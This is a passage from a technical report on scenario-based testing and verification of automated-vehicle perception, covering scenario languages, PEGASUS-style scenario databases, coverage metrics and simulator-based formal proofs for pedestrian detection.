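| Gap when the van starts to move over | 10 to 60 m | 30 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6 s | 4 s |

The two speed ranges overlap, so the logical scenario also needs the condition that the van is slower than the car. In the concrete scenario, the car closes on the van at 30 km/h, or 8.3 meters per second. Unless the car slows down, it reaches the van after 3.6 seconds, before the lane change is over.

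The ranges also permit a van that pulls out at 70 km/h, 10 meters ahead of a car doing 130 km/h. To avoid hitting it, the car would have to brake at almost 14 meters per second squared from the first instant, twice what Diviš and colleagues assume for a dry road. Somebody has to decide whether a collision in this case counts as a failure of the car.

None of the three scenario levels includes that decision. Menzel and colleagues point out that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behavior, for example that the car never comes within 5 meters of the van.

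Even "concrete" is ambiguous. The values in the table describe how the test starts and what the van does, but the automated car's path depends on its own software, and the van's exact path depends on the simulator's model of a van. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish a concrete scenario before execution, which fixes the inputs, from one after execution, which records where everything was at each moment.

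### What the main languages can express

ASAM maintains two languages under the name OpenSCENARIO. The older one, OpenSCENARIO XML, reached version 1.4.0 in May 2026. A file contains a storyboard with stories, which consist of acts. An act begins when a condition becomes true, for example when the automated car comes within 30 meters of the van. Events then determine when actions, such as a lane change, happen. Engineers can prescribe an exact trajectory or replace fixed values with parameters to run many variants of one file. A carmaker used the format to write logical scenarios for the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, but Neurohr and colleagues note that the standard omitted conditions between parameters, such as "the van is slower than the car".

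The format describes a maneuver unambiguously, but ASAM (2026) cautions that different simulators may produce different results from the same description.

Scenic, a language from researchers in California, treats a scenario as a probability distribution. Each run of a Scenic program draws a scene, meaning an arrangement of objects at one moment, and objects can also have behaviors that unfold from there. The following program, in simplified Scenic, describes a cut-in:

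```
weather = Uniform('sunny', 'rainy')
trigger = Range(10, 60)

behavior CutIn():
    do FollowLane() until (distance from self to ego) < trigger
    do LaneChange()
    do FollowLane()

ego = Car on road
van = Car offset by Range(3, 4) @ Range(70, 100),
    with behavior CutIn()
require van in road
```

The first line picks sunny or rainy weather with equal probability. The second draws a distance uniformly between 10 and 60 meters. The next four lines define a behavior in which a vehicle keeps to its lane until its distance from the automated car, `ego`, falls below the drawn value, then changes lanes and carries on.

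The line that starts with `ego` puts the automated car at a random point on any road in the map. The next two lines place a second vehicle 3 to 4 meters to its right and 70 to 100 meters ahead, and give it the cut-in behavior. If the automated car is in the rightmost lane, the second vehicle lands on the grass. The last line rules this out, so Scenic discards any such scene and draws another.

The program has two gaps. It doesn't specify speeds, so if the van is as fast as the car, the distance never shrinks and no cut-in takes place. It also uses `van` only as a variable name for a `Car` object, so the simulator may well draw a hatchback.

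ASAM's newer language, OpenSCENARIO DSL (version 2.2.0, March 2026), addresses the first gap by letting users write an abstract scenario, which states constraints on what must happen. A tool then looks for roads, speeds and movements that satisfy those constraints. If the scenario requires a cut-in, a simulation run without one would violate them. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), the language has no built-in way to give parameter values a probability distribution, though users can add one with external code.

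OpenSCENARIO DSL also has commands for test goals. A team can divide the car's speed between 10 and 130 km/h into 12 steps of 10 km/h and ask for at least five cut-ins in each. It can also record the time to collision and set a failure threshold for it. ASAM's *7.5 Coverage* explains how to compute a grade from the share of steps observed, but leaves this calculation out of the standard.

A constraint can still differ from what its author meant. In ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction*, the code in one example requires a road with at least two lanes and an emergency vehicle that cuts in on the right, but the explanation below it describes a road with more than two lanes and a cut-in from the left. The mismatch is harmless in a manual, but a tool would follow the code, so a test team that made the same mistake would get valid simulations of the wrong maneuver.

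Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, give part of the language an exact meaning. They define a trace τ as a sequence of states, each of which lists every vehicle's position, speed and lane. A trace then either satisfies a scenario or doesn't. For example, "first φ₁, then φ₂" holds between times t and t′ under this condition:

(τ, t, t′) ⊨ φ₁ · φ₂ if and only if there is a time t″ between t and t′ such that (τ, t, t″) ⊨ φ₁ and (τ, t″, t′) ⊨ φ₂

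The open-source tool RoadLogic uses a logic solver to plan the maneuver, has a motion planner carry it out in simulation, and checks the resulting trace against the scenario. It was tested on seven scenarios, such as overtaking and following. All 70 simulations in the first experiment satisfied their scenarios but looked much alike. Sampling starting distances and other parameters at random made the simulations more varied, but some violated the scenario and some attempts ran out of time.

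RoadLogic also applies rules that the scenario's author did not write. For example, it forbids collisions and doesn't let vehicles stop once they have started. These are sensible defaults, but another tool could use different ones and generate a different set of overtaking maneuvers from the same text.

Traffic Sequence Charts, which German researchers introduced in 2017, express constraints as pictures. Each picture shows the vehicles' relative positions during one phase, and a formal logic of space and time determines what the sequence means. In an example from Neurohr and colleagues, a tractor holds up n red cars on a country road while m blue cars approach in the other lane. The first picture shows the red cars behind the tractor, and the last shows them in front of it. The phase between these pictures is empty, so anything may happen in it.

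The chart therefore covers every order in which the red cars can overtake, every order in which they can end up, and every way of letting blue cars pass first. That makes at least (n!)² × (m+n)!/(m! n!) different maneuvers, or 360 for three red cars and two blue ones. Writing them all out as a logical scenario would be impractical. But the chart only limits the tractor to 40 km/h or less, so it also covers a tractor that stops or drives backwards, whether or not anyone intended that.

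Neurohr and colleagues conclude that logical scenarios are easier to sample, because software only has to pick numbers from ranges. Abstract scenarios are better for checking whether a recorded drive matches a scenario, and experts can use them to write down general knowledge such as traffic rules.

Someone still has to translate the words of a functional scenario into code, a step that ASAM says often depends on experience or subjective interpretation. A language model can draft the code, and a tool can then check that the code is valid and that each simulation satisfies it. Neither check would reveal a translation error, such as placing the van on the wrong side.

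### From simulation to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested how well results from a scenario program carry over to a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and ran the open-source driving software Apollo in the copy and in a real Lincoln sedan.

In their Scenic program, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. The program samples three values: a delay of 7 to 15 seconds before the pedestrian sets off, a distance of 4 to 7 meters before the hesitation, and a pause of 1 to 3 seconds. A separate formula gives the pass condition:

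G(dist > 2.5 m)

G means "at all times", and dist is the distance between the centers of the car and the pedestrian. The condition is exact but crude. The car's front bumper is 2.1 meters from its center and its sides are 0.95 meters from it, so a pedestrian 45 centimeters ahead of the bumper satisfies the condition, while one 1.5 meters from the door violates it.

The team ran 1,294 simulations with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures, and about 2% violated the condition. They picked two unsafe tests and five safe ones, three of which were close to failing, and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

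| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Runs with the same result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Safe | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

A track run was therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe if the simulation had been unsafe. This makes simulation useful for choosing tests when setting up the track takes eight people half a day. The sample is too small to conclude much more. If all the runs were independent, the true agreement for unsafe tests could be from about 25% to 91%.

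The minimum distance varied a great deal between runs. In one test it was 5.85 meters in simulation and 1.94 meters in the first run on the track. In another it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 meters over five runs. When the team fed the track's recorded timings back into the simulator, the maximum difference between the car's simulated and real paths was 5 to 11 on a scale that combines meters and seconds. If the whole difference were in distance, guaranteeing 2.5 meters on the track would require at least 7.5 meters in simulation, where none of the seven tests reached 6. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

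In one run, the car hit the dummy because Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. The researchers attributed four of the other five unsafe runs to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. They found these causes by replaying Apollo's internal data, since the pass condition refers only to distance and could not be used to distinguish them.

The team originally wanted the dummy to start moving when the car came within a certain distance, but the platform that moved the dummy couldn't do this. So they rewrote the scenario to use a time delay, and someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

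### Searching recordings for a scenario

A failure in simulation may be due only to unrealistic images, and recreating every scenario on a track to check is slow. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) propose searching real recordings for the same situation instead, in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*. If a detector misses cars 4 to 10 meters ahead in simulation, engineers write a Scenic program describing that situation, find the real images that match it, and run the detector on them.

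An image matches if the program generates its labels with a probability (or, for continuous values, a probability density) above zero. The software must pair each object in the program with a different labeled object. It ignores any extra labeled objects, so an unrelated pedestrian does not prevent a match. It then translates the program into equations and inequalities and uses a solver to check whether the labeled positions satisfy them.

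This version handles only single moments. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to behavior over time. At each time step, the algorithm compares what the program allows a vehicle to do, such as follow its lane or change lanes, with what the labels record. It was more accurate and orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about video in ordinary language.

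Both methods search only the labels, not the images. If annotators left out a half-hidden pedestrian, a search for half-hidden pedestrians will miss that scene, even though it may be the one the engineers need. Behavior labels can also come from a neural network, which makes the search depend on another learned component. An empty result still shows that the data contain no labeled example of the situation.

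### What the vocabulary leaves undefined

In Seshia and colleagues' terms, a scenario program describes the environment E. A pass condition adds a property Φ, but for the whole car. If perception misses the van in the cut-in, but the car is already slowing down for an exit and stays well behind, the test still passes. Neither the program nor the pass condition specifies what perception should have reported.

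The description of the environment is precise only in terms that are defined elsewhere. In the formal semantics that Kim and colleagues give for Scenic, `FollowLane` and `LaneChange` are just names. If a driver drifts over the line and back, whoever labels the recording decides whether that was a lane change. `Pedestrian` refers to whatever figures the simulator's makers have built, and "rainy" is a setting that one simulator may render as drizzle and another as a cloudburst. Both simulators would run the program correctly, but their camera images would be very different.

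Every specification relies on terms defined elsewhere. The rule for a sorted list relies on "less than", which has a mathematical definition that is the same on every computer, but the definition of `Pedestrian` ends in a set of 3D models. This is the grounding problem that Salay and Czarnecki found in their rules about legs and torsos. The simulator's record of where it placed each pedestrian avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of pedestrians it can draw.

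For perception, a scenario program is therefore a precondition, like an operational design domain (ODD), but more detailed. Two towns can have the same ODD even if pedestrians step out between parked cars in one and wait for the green light in the other. A scenario program can describe this difference, including how far a pedestrian walks before hesitating.

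## Scenario databases and coverage arguments since the PEGASUS project

A scenario program describes one kind of situation, but a car on public roads encounters many. A developer who has tested cut-ins, hesitating pedestrians and other scenarios must still argue that the tests together cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). Carmakers used to base this argument on the distance driven in tests, but automated driving would require impractically long distances. In 2016, German companies and research institutes therefore started PEGASUS, a publicly funded project on how to build the argument from a collection of scenarios instead.

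### What PEGASUS built for the highway

PEGASUS ran until June 2019. Its example was a "highway chauffeur", a function that drives by itself on motorways but can hand control back to a person. *PEGASUS* (Speh, Brade and colleagues), the final report of the supplier Bosch, says the project's main questions were how good an automated vehicle has to be and how to prove that it is that good.

The project used a six-layer model to describe scenarios uniformly. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) call this model the core of the method. The right-hand column applies it to a cut-in.

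| Layer | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road | Two lanes, slight bend |
| 2 | Fixed objects and signs | Guardrail, speed limit |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Yellow roadworks markings |
| 4 | Moving objects | A van and the automated car |
| 5 | Environment | Rain at dusk |
| 6 | Digital information | A radio warning about the roadworks |

Suppose a motorway recording shows a van pulling out and the driver behind it having to brake hard. Software converts the recording into a common format, rates how critical the situation was and assigns it to a logical scenario. The database stores this cut-in with others like it. Test engineers then select parameter values for the scenario, run the resulting tests in simulation and repeat some on a proving ground or in traffic. The results become evidence in a safety argument.

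The method called for information on accidents that human drivers caused, traffic rules they break, situations they handle without an accident, and suspected weaknesses of automation. A test result means something different for each. If the car avoids a crash that a human driver had, this supports the claim that it drives better than people do. If it crashes too, it has done no worse than the human driver. But if it brakes hard for a shadow, it has failed where a human driver would not.

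The safety argument only gave reasons for believing that the method could produce suitable evidence. Some partners thought it would show that a tested car was safe, and Speh and colleagues had to correct them. Bosch listed seven groups of influences on the highway chauffeur, including other road users, the road, the sensors and the weather. Nobody could test all the combinations, so Bosch varied only the road users and the surroundings in its example situations, and did not claim that these situations were complete.

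### From motorways to city streets

PEGASUS's successor, Verification and Validation Methods (VVM), extended the approach to urban traffic, where cyclists, trams and people between parked cars can combine in far more ways than vehicles on a motorway. Its researchers looked for criticality phenomena, circumstances associated with increased danger, such as a parked van that hides the curb. Suppose recordings show six near misses per 1,000 crossings with such a van and two per 1,000 without one. Researchers would look for the cause, perhaps that drivers see pedestrians half a second later, and then derive scenarios that vary how much of the curb the van hides.

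This brings scenario databases closer to perception, because a van that hides a pedestrian from a driver usually hides the pedestrian from a camera too. However, recordings of human traffic mainly show what endangers human drivers. Speh and colleagues point out that a scenario may be harmless until the automation fails, so no measure of criticality can identify it in advance without knowledge of how that system behaves. For example, a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van would cause no near misses among human drivers, but a detector might report a cyclist and make the car brake.

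Several organizations have built their own scenario databases. StreetWise, from the Dutch research organization TNO, extracts scenarios from recorded driving and sorts them into categories such as cut-ins. Safety Pool, which WMG at the University of Warwick runs with Deepen AI, collects scenarios from different contributors and organizes them by ODD. The EU-funded SUNRISE project worked on a common way to query several databases while their owners keep the data.

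Sharing scenarios saves effort, but the databases have to define their labels the same way. If one database counts any lane change within 60 meters ahead as a cut-in and another counts only those within 30 meters, a developer who requests 1,000 cut-ins from each will get two different tests.

### The coverage argument, link by link

With such a database, a developer can argue that the car passed the tests, that the tests represent the ODD, and that the car is therefore acceptably safe throughout the ODD. The tests represent the ODD only if the scenario categories are complete and have the right parameters and ranges, the tested values are close enough together, and the simulation matches the road. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) lists 16 considerations that developers have to support with evidence,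 most of which concern one of these conditions.

Nobody can guarantee that the categories are complete. Experts overlook combinations, and a search through recorded data finds only what the data contain. Neurohr and colleagues therefore ask for either evidence of completeness or an argument for each omission. Statistical methods can estimate how many types of scenario are missing from a dataset, but only for a given definition of "type". Traffic also changes, so a list that was complete when engineers wrote it may lack a new kind of vehicle by the time the car is on sale.

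Engineers often use software to search a logical scenario for the most dangerous parameter values, but this search can only find dangers that depend on those parameters and that the simulator computes accurately. For example, if a cut-in scenario has parameters only for speed, gap and duration, the software will never test a white van against a bright sky.

To justify the ranges, developers have to show that their recording locations represent the operational design domain and that their sensors measured accurately enough. They also have to choose values within the ranges. Choosing them by how often they occur makes the tests resemble normal traffic, but developers who do this assume that common situations matter most. A rare combination, such as a very slow van and a very short gap, may cause a crash.

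The number of tests grows quickly as the spacing between tested values shrinks. If a team tests the logical cut-in scenario tabulated earlier in steps of 10 km/h, 10 meters and one second, there are 600 tests in which the van is slower than the car. Halving every step increases this to 7,029.

Testers can skip the values in between if a small change in a parameter changes the result only slightly, as it does with braking. If the van is 30 km/h slower and enters the lane instantly, the car has to brake at about 1.2 meters per second squared from a gap of 30 meters, 1.0 from 35 meters and 0.9 from 40 meters, so a team that has tested 30 and 40 meters learns little from testing 35.

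There is no such assurance for a learned detector, which could recognize the van at 30 and 40 meters but miss it at 35, where the van's white side lines up with the sky. Neurohr and colleagues note that machine learning algorithms can misclassify an input after a minor change, so developers who rely on smoothness in perception can't easily assume it and have to demonstrate it. In practice, detectors often give similar answers for similar images, and a car sees the van in many frames, so a single miss may do no harm. But developers need to measure this for each detector, because passing tests at 30 and 40 meters doesn't establish it.

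The last link is the simulation, which combines models of the surroundings, other road users and the sensors. These models and their interaction all have to be valid. Bosch built radar and camera models for PEGASUS, but Speh and colleagues report that no metrics for the validity of sensor models were available and that the project could not settle the question.

Even if every step in the coverage argument is sound, someone has to combine thousands of test results into one judgment. PEGASUS proposed evaluating each run for safe distances, collisions, who caused them and whether the car reduced the harm. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that a simple success rate is enough for safety goals, although it may suffice for a comfort function. A car that passes 99.9% of its cut-in tests could still fail whenever a van of a particular shape cuts in.

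Speh and colleagues looked for ways the evidence might not support the argument. For example, software might rate a harmless cut-in as critical, and the car's success in it would then count as proof of a skill that the cut-in didn't require. They warn that if developers don't find and resolve such doubts, the method could systematically accept cars with unacceptable risks.

### How a database reaches 100%

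Coverage metrics quantify parts of this argument. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, tried several on highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 kilometers of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car, or "ego vehicle", and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten StreetWise categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle".

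One metric uses tags that describe relevant aspects of the ODD. Let N(t, c) be the number of scenarios in category c with tag t. For T tags, C categories and a required number n of examples, the coverage is:

Coverage(n) = [sum over all t and c of min(n, N(t, c))] / (n × T × C)

The minimum prevents 5,000 examples of a common combination from making up for too few examples of a rare one. The next four counts, from highD, are for scenarios in which the ego vehicle and another vehicle change lanes at the same time.

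| Tag | Ego changes lanes with a vehicle behind | Ego merges into an occupied lane |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle moves left | 32 | 13 |
| Other vehicle moves right | 12 | 15 |

If the team requires ten examples of each combination (n = 10), all four combinations have enough, and coverage is 40/40, or 100%. If it requires 20, coverage is (20 + 13 + 12 + 15)/80, or 75%. If it requires 100, coverage is 72/400, or 18%. For the full set of 18 tags and ten categories, coverage is also 100% when n is 10. De Gelder and colleagues do not specify which n or score would be good enough, but they suggest using other metrics to choose n.

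A second metric is the share of recorded time when at least one scenario is under way. The ten categories covered about 75%. The rest of the time, there were either no other vehicles around or none that fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the score to 100%.

This would require no additional driving or testing. The score depends on the choice of categories as much as on the recordings, and vague categories are the easiest to satisfy. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also cover every moment. "No leading vehicle" is more informative, but it still doesn't distinguish an empty lane from one with a lost tire in it.

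The metric is more useful for finding gaps. A gap of 25% gives engineers a reason to look at the uncovered moments, where they may find a kind of situation they had overlooked. A third metric, the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario, makes it harder to get a high score with vague categories. On highD, this share drops substantially once vehicles in adjacent lanes count as nearby, because they play a main part only at certain times, such as when they overtake the ego vehicle or it overtakes them. It drops further if vehicles two lanes away count too, since none of the ten categories gives them a main part. A high score can still be wrong if the software that extracts the scenarios reports cut-ins that did not happen.

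### Trees and graphs

A flat list of categories gives little information about combinations, such as a pedestrian crossing in heavy traffic at a junction. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges features in a tree, so that a feature such as a lane change appears only under roads with several lanes. Logical formulas determine which features a recording has. Each combination the tree permits is a scenario class, and coverage is the share of classes that appear at least once in the recordings.

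They applied this to 1,104 hours of simulated city driving, counted separately for each vehicle and divided into 113,767 segments. The table shows how coverage depends on the part of the tree they used.

| Features | Classes covered |
|---|---|
| Road, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Environment and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different environments | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
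| Road and other road users combined | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The recordings are the same in every row, so a developer could truthfully report 100% or 26% coverage. The low figure does not necessarily mean the testing was poor. Some of the permitted combinations may be impossible, and others were unlikely on the simulator's maps, where the only yield sign was on a small side road that rarely had much traffic. The main advantage of a tree is that it can be used to list the missing combinations. With all features included, the list had 3,702 entries, too many to examine one by one, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together.

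Their formulas also contain decisions that the percentages don't show. A pedestrian counts as having crossed only if they are at some moment in the car's lane and no more than 10 meters ahead of the car. Someone who leaves the lane when the car is 12 meters away does not count, although a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 meters to stop on a dry road.

Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and edges record who is following, beside or facing whom. Software searches the graph for 18 hand-made patterns, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another alongside. A pattern can match part of a larger scene, so the method works for any number of road users. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes in a combined set of real-world recordings from the United States and scenes from the simulator CARLA.

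Comparing the two sources is more informative than looking at the total. In 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane at an intersection, which can suddenly reveal what was in front of it. A team could use this difference to improve its simulated traffic. The comparison doesn't require an agreed list of everything that can happen, but it assumes that the real recordings are a good standard.

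To avoid choosing patterns by hand, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network that turns each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes end up close together. Engineers can then look for regions with many real scenes and few simulated ones. People still have to define "similar", and here they did so by training the network to treat a scene as equivalent to a copy with slightly different speeds and distances and some of the edges removed. That definition is harder for a reviewer to read than the list of categories it replaces.

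### What trajectories leave out

The highD experiment and the tree and graph methods all work with road users' positions, speeds and types on a map. A planner takes in roughly this information, so a database of trajectories can test one well. A perception system has to produce this information from sensor data, so a stored trajectory provides the expected output for a perception test but not the input.

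In a trajectory database, a truck with plain gray sides and a polished tanker that reflects the road are the same scenario if they follow the same path at the same speed, but a detector may find one and miss the other. Speh and colleagues mention that vans with special loads or bodies can cause detection problems. Trajectories also omit the height of the sun, dirt on the lens, radar echoes from a guardrail and the color of a pedestrian's coat.

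Recordings can also hide perception failures. When an instrumented car collects the data, its sensors and software determine which road users enter the database. If they miss a pedestrian, the database records an empty crossing. De Gelder and colleagues treat this as a question of completeness rather than coverage, and note that coverage can be high even when trajectories are missing. Drone footage gives a better view, but it includes vehicles that a driver could not see. The highD experiment assumed that each car could see every vehicle within 100 meters, including any behind a truck. The simulated recordings that Schallau and colleagues used also assume perfect perception.

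Developers can sensibly test planning with trajectories and perception with labeled images, as long as the two sets of tests describe the same situations. A 1% miss rate for pedestrians on open sidewalks is little help in judging a scenario in which a child runs out from behind a van. The labeled images would have to include enough children in that position, at that distance and in that light.

Another option is to add perception-specific details to the layers. Layer 5 can already include rain and darkness, and engineers could add clothing and surface materials to layer 4, or create a separate layer for sensor effects. De Gelder and colleagues' formula works with such tags too. Suppose a team wants 100 pedestrian crossings for each of three conditions and has 200 in rain, 40 at night and none in low sun. Its coverage is (100 + 40 + 0)/300, or 47%, and the tags reveal the shortage of night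 and low-sun crossings.

However, the formula checks each tag separately. With 100 crossings on rainy days and 100 on dry nights, the team would have full coverage of rain, dry weather, day and night without testing a rainy night. Requiring every combination would fix this, but adding ten sun positions, eight coat colors and three degrees of wetness multiplies the number of tests by 240. Teams can instead test every pair of conditions, which requires far fewer tests but will miss some failures that occur only when three conditions combine. As with written ODDs, people can also add only the conditions they have thought of.

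A system could instead assess coverage from the sensor data. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a project of Stanford University and the driving company Nuro, starts with short camera clips in which people have labeled conflicts between road users. It uses these labels to adapt a large vision-language model, which then labels many more clips. A small network learns to predict the labels from features that the car's perception software has already computed, so checking a large fleet's recordings takes little computation.

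The input is richer than a trajectory, but the labels come from a list of 95 types of conflict, such as rear-end and head-on, that researchers developed to study human drivers. Low sun has no label of its own because it is not a conflict. People see only the clips selected by other measurements, such as hard braking or a short distance to a collision, and a car that drives past a pedestrian it never detected may not brake. Because the small network depends on the perception software's features, a pedestrian who left no trace in them would also be missing from the coverage estimate.

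## Simulators as definitions of what the sensors can see

A simulator can render the camera images that a trajectory database lacks, and the correct label for each image is known because the simulator places the pedestrians before rendering it. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin et al.) uses a simulator to supply both missing parts of its formula for pedestrian detection.

### Filling in the blanks

The simulator is a function g. It takes a configuration s, which lists the road, the weather, the pedestrians' positions and everything else needed to draw the scene, and returns an image g(s). A realistic simulator may need millions of such parameters. If S is the set of all configurations and f is the detector, the requirement becomes:

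∀s ∈ S, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

This formula begins with S, a list of parameters and their permitted values, instead of a set of images that nobody can describe. Φ is also easier to write because it can refer to s. For example, s already contains the number and positions of the pedestrians, so nobody has to find them in the pixels to check the detector's output.

For every pedestrian in s who is within 50 meters and at least one-fifth visible, Φ might require the detector to return a box whose intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. An annotator has to guess whether someone behind a van is 15% or 25% visible, but a simulator can count the pixels. People still have to choose these three thresholds.

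The visibility limit turns out to be essential. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also propose a more ambitious property, in which a perception module p recovers the whole configuration from the image with an error of at most ε:

∀s ∈ S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

If two configurations differ only in whether there is a pedestrian completely hidden behind a truck, they produce the same image, so p gives the same answer for both. That answer can be within ε of both configurations only if they are within 2ε of each other, and adding a pedestrian changes the configuration by much more than that. Even a perfect perception module would therefore violate the property. The paper allows p to recover only the parameters that matter, such as the pedestrians' locations, but a hidden pedestrian matters too, so the property can hold only if Φ leaves out what the camera cannot see.

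### A proof for 49 pixels

The researchers tried their idea on a toy problem. Their simulator is a short Python script that draws obstacles as single white pixels on a black image. A small neural network should output "change direction" if an obstacle is in the bottom half of the image and "no change" otherwise. The researchers translated the trained network into logical formulas and used solvers to search for a counterexample, an image with an obstacle in the bottom half for which the network does not output "change direction".

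The solver z3 showed that there was none for images of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels, taking 0.04, 30 and 434 seconds respectively. Another solver, CVC4, handled the two smaller sizes but exceeded the one-hour limit on the largest. A network that always answered "change direction" would also pass this check, so the researchers formulated the converse property, that the network never gives the warning without an obstacle.

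It is less clear which images the largest proof covers, so S is ambiguous even for a simulator this simple. The paper counts 19,650 images of 7 by 7 pixels, which is the number with at most three white pixels. However, the constraint it describes for the solver only requires each pixel to be black or white, and about 563 trillion images satisfy that. The difference matters because a computer could run the network on all 19,650 images, probably in less time than the solver took, but could not test all 563 trillion.

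Scaling up is hard because g has to become part of the formula. In the toy problem, g is a constraint on pixel values, but in a driving simulator it computes shadows, reflections and textures. CEA List, the French institute where some of the researchers worked, announced in *Trusted AI* (2020) that the next stage would be a full-scale system. The project page, LRI's *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists 7 by 7 pixels as the largest image size and describes larger images as in progress. A camera image of 1000 by 600 pixels has more than 12,000 times as many pixels as a 7 by 7 image.

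Even a full-scale proof would hold only for pedestrians as g draws them. The researchers' example of a provable property starts from a simulator that "defines pedestrians as a certain pattern of pixels". If the simulator has no figure in a wheelchair, no s in S contains one, and the detector can satisfy the formula without recognizing a wheelchair user. A labeled dataset can have the same gap, but a proof covers every combination of the things the simulator can draw, not just a sample.

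Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that one could prove the property for several simulators, as long as they share the parameters that matter. This would help if different people had designed each simulator's pedestrians, but much less if the pedestrians all came from the same supplier.

### Simulators that a verifier can handle

Later research keeps the structure of the CAMUS formula but replaces the rendering engine with something easier to analyze, and usually changes Φ as well. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that safety properties are harder to define for images, and that a practical approach is to approximate perception and move the problem to the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. The property might then be that the car always stops before it reaches an obstacle. This can be stated exactly,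 but it is a requirement on the whole vehicle, not on perception.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from examples to produce realistic images, can replace the camera. The GAN turns each state into an image, the controller turns the image into a command, and the verifier can treat the two networks as one with only a few inputs. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies an emergency braking problem of this type. The best earlier verifier left 38% of the possible states unresolved, and the paper's method resolves all of them. A group of starting states counts as resolved if the software either proves it safe or finds a run from it that ends badly, so a car could still be unsafe in many states even when all of them are resolved.

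A GAN varies its images using random numbers that have no physical meaning. A proof might cover all values of these numbers between −1 and 1, but nobody can tell whether that includes dusk. In terms of CAMUS, part of s can no longer be interpreted. Akinwande and colleagues therefore built a "stochastic world model", which varies its images through a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. On a color-image version of the braking problem, which nobody had verified before, they resolved over 80% of the states. Their model reproduces held-out images more faithfully than the GANs do, with up to 130 times fewer parameters.

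The design that makes the model easy to verify also restricts the images it can produce. The physical quantities only rescale and shift the channels of the image, which keeps the geometry of the scene tied to the vehicle's state. They can dim the light on an obstacle but are not meant to change its shape. The training images also come from a simulator, so the proof applies to a model of a road simulator. Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

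*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the variety by using a world model that generates exactly one image for each state. This simplifies verification, and the paper evaluates the approach on four vision-based control problems. The drawback is that the model leaves out changes a real camera would record from the same place, such as the difference in light between noon and dusk.

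Another approach is to calculate the image from geometry instead of learning it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives the parameters of its image generator from the geometry of the camera and the object. This yields certified limits on the error in a network's estimates of the object's position and orientation. The method is promising for objects whose shape engineers know exactly, which could include traffic signs. It seems hard to apply to a pedestrian in a long coat, whose geometry is difficult to specify.

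The largest scenes so far come from photographs. A Gaussian splat scene is a cloud of soft, colored, partly transparent blobs that software fits to photographs of a real place. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes limits on every image a camera could take of such a scene as the camera moves or turns within a given range. In its example, the camera moves 10 centimeters sideways past a toy bulldozer, and the method produces two images, one with the lowest possible value of each pixel and one with the highest. The method handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. It is 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method, which worked on scenes made of triangles and did not allow the camera to turn.

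Limits of this kind admit many images that no camera could take. Suppose the edge of a white van can fall anywhere along a row of ten pixels. The row can then look 11 different ways, but the limits allow each pixel to be dark or bright independently, so they admit 1,024 patterns. To prove that a detector always finds the van, a verifier using these limits would have to show that the detector succeeds on all 1,024. Li and colleagues leave that proof to other tools because their method bounds only the images, not the detector's response to them.

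### Where the pedestrians come from

Driving companies mostly use simulators to test and train their systems, not to prove anything about them. The companies still rely on the simulator's definition of a pedestrian, which takes a different form in each type of simulator.

In simulators with hand-built graphics, such as the open-source CARLA, people design the pedestrians, clothes and streets. Gaps are easier to find in these simulators than in any other type, because a reviewer can look through the library and notice, for example, that no pedestrian uses crutches. But the images can look artificial, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to a simplistic representation.

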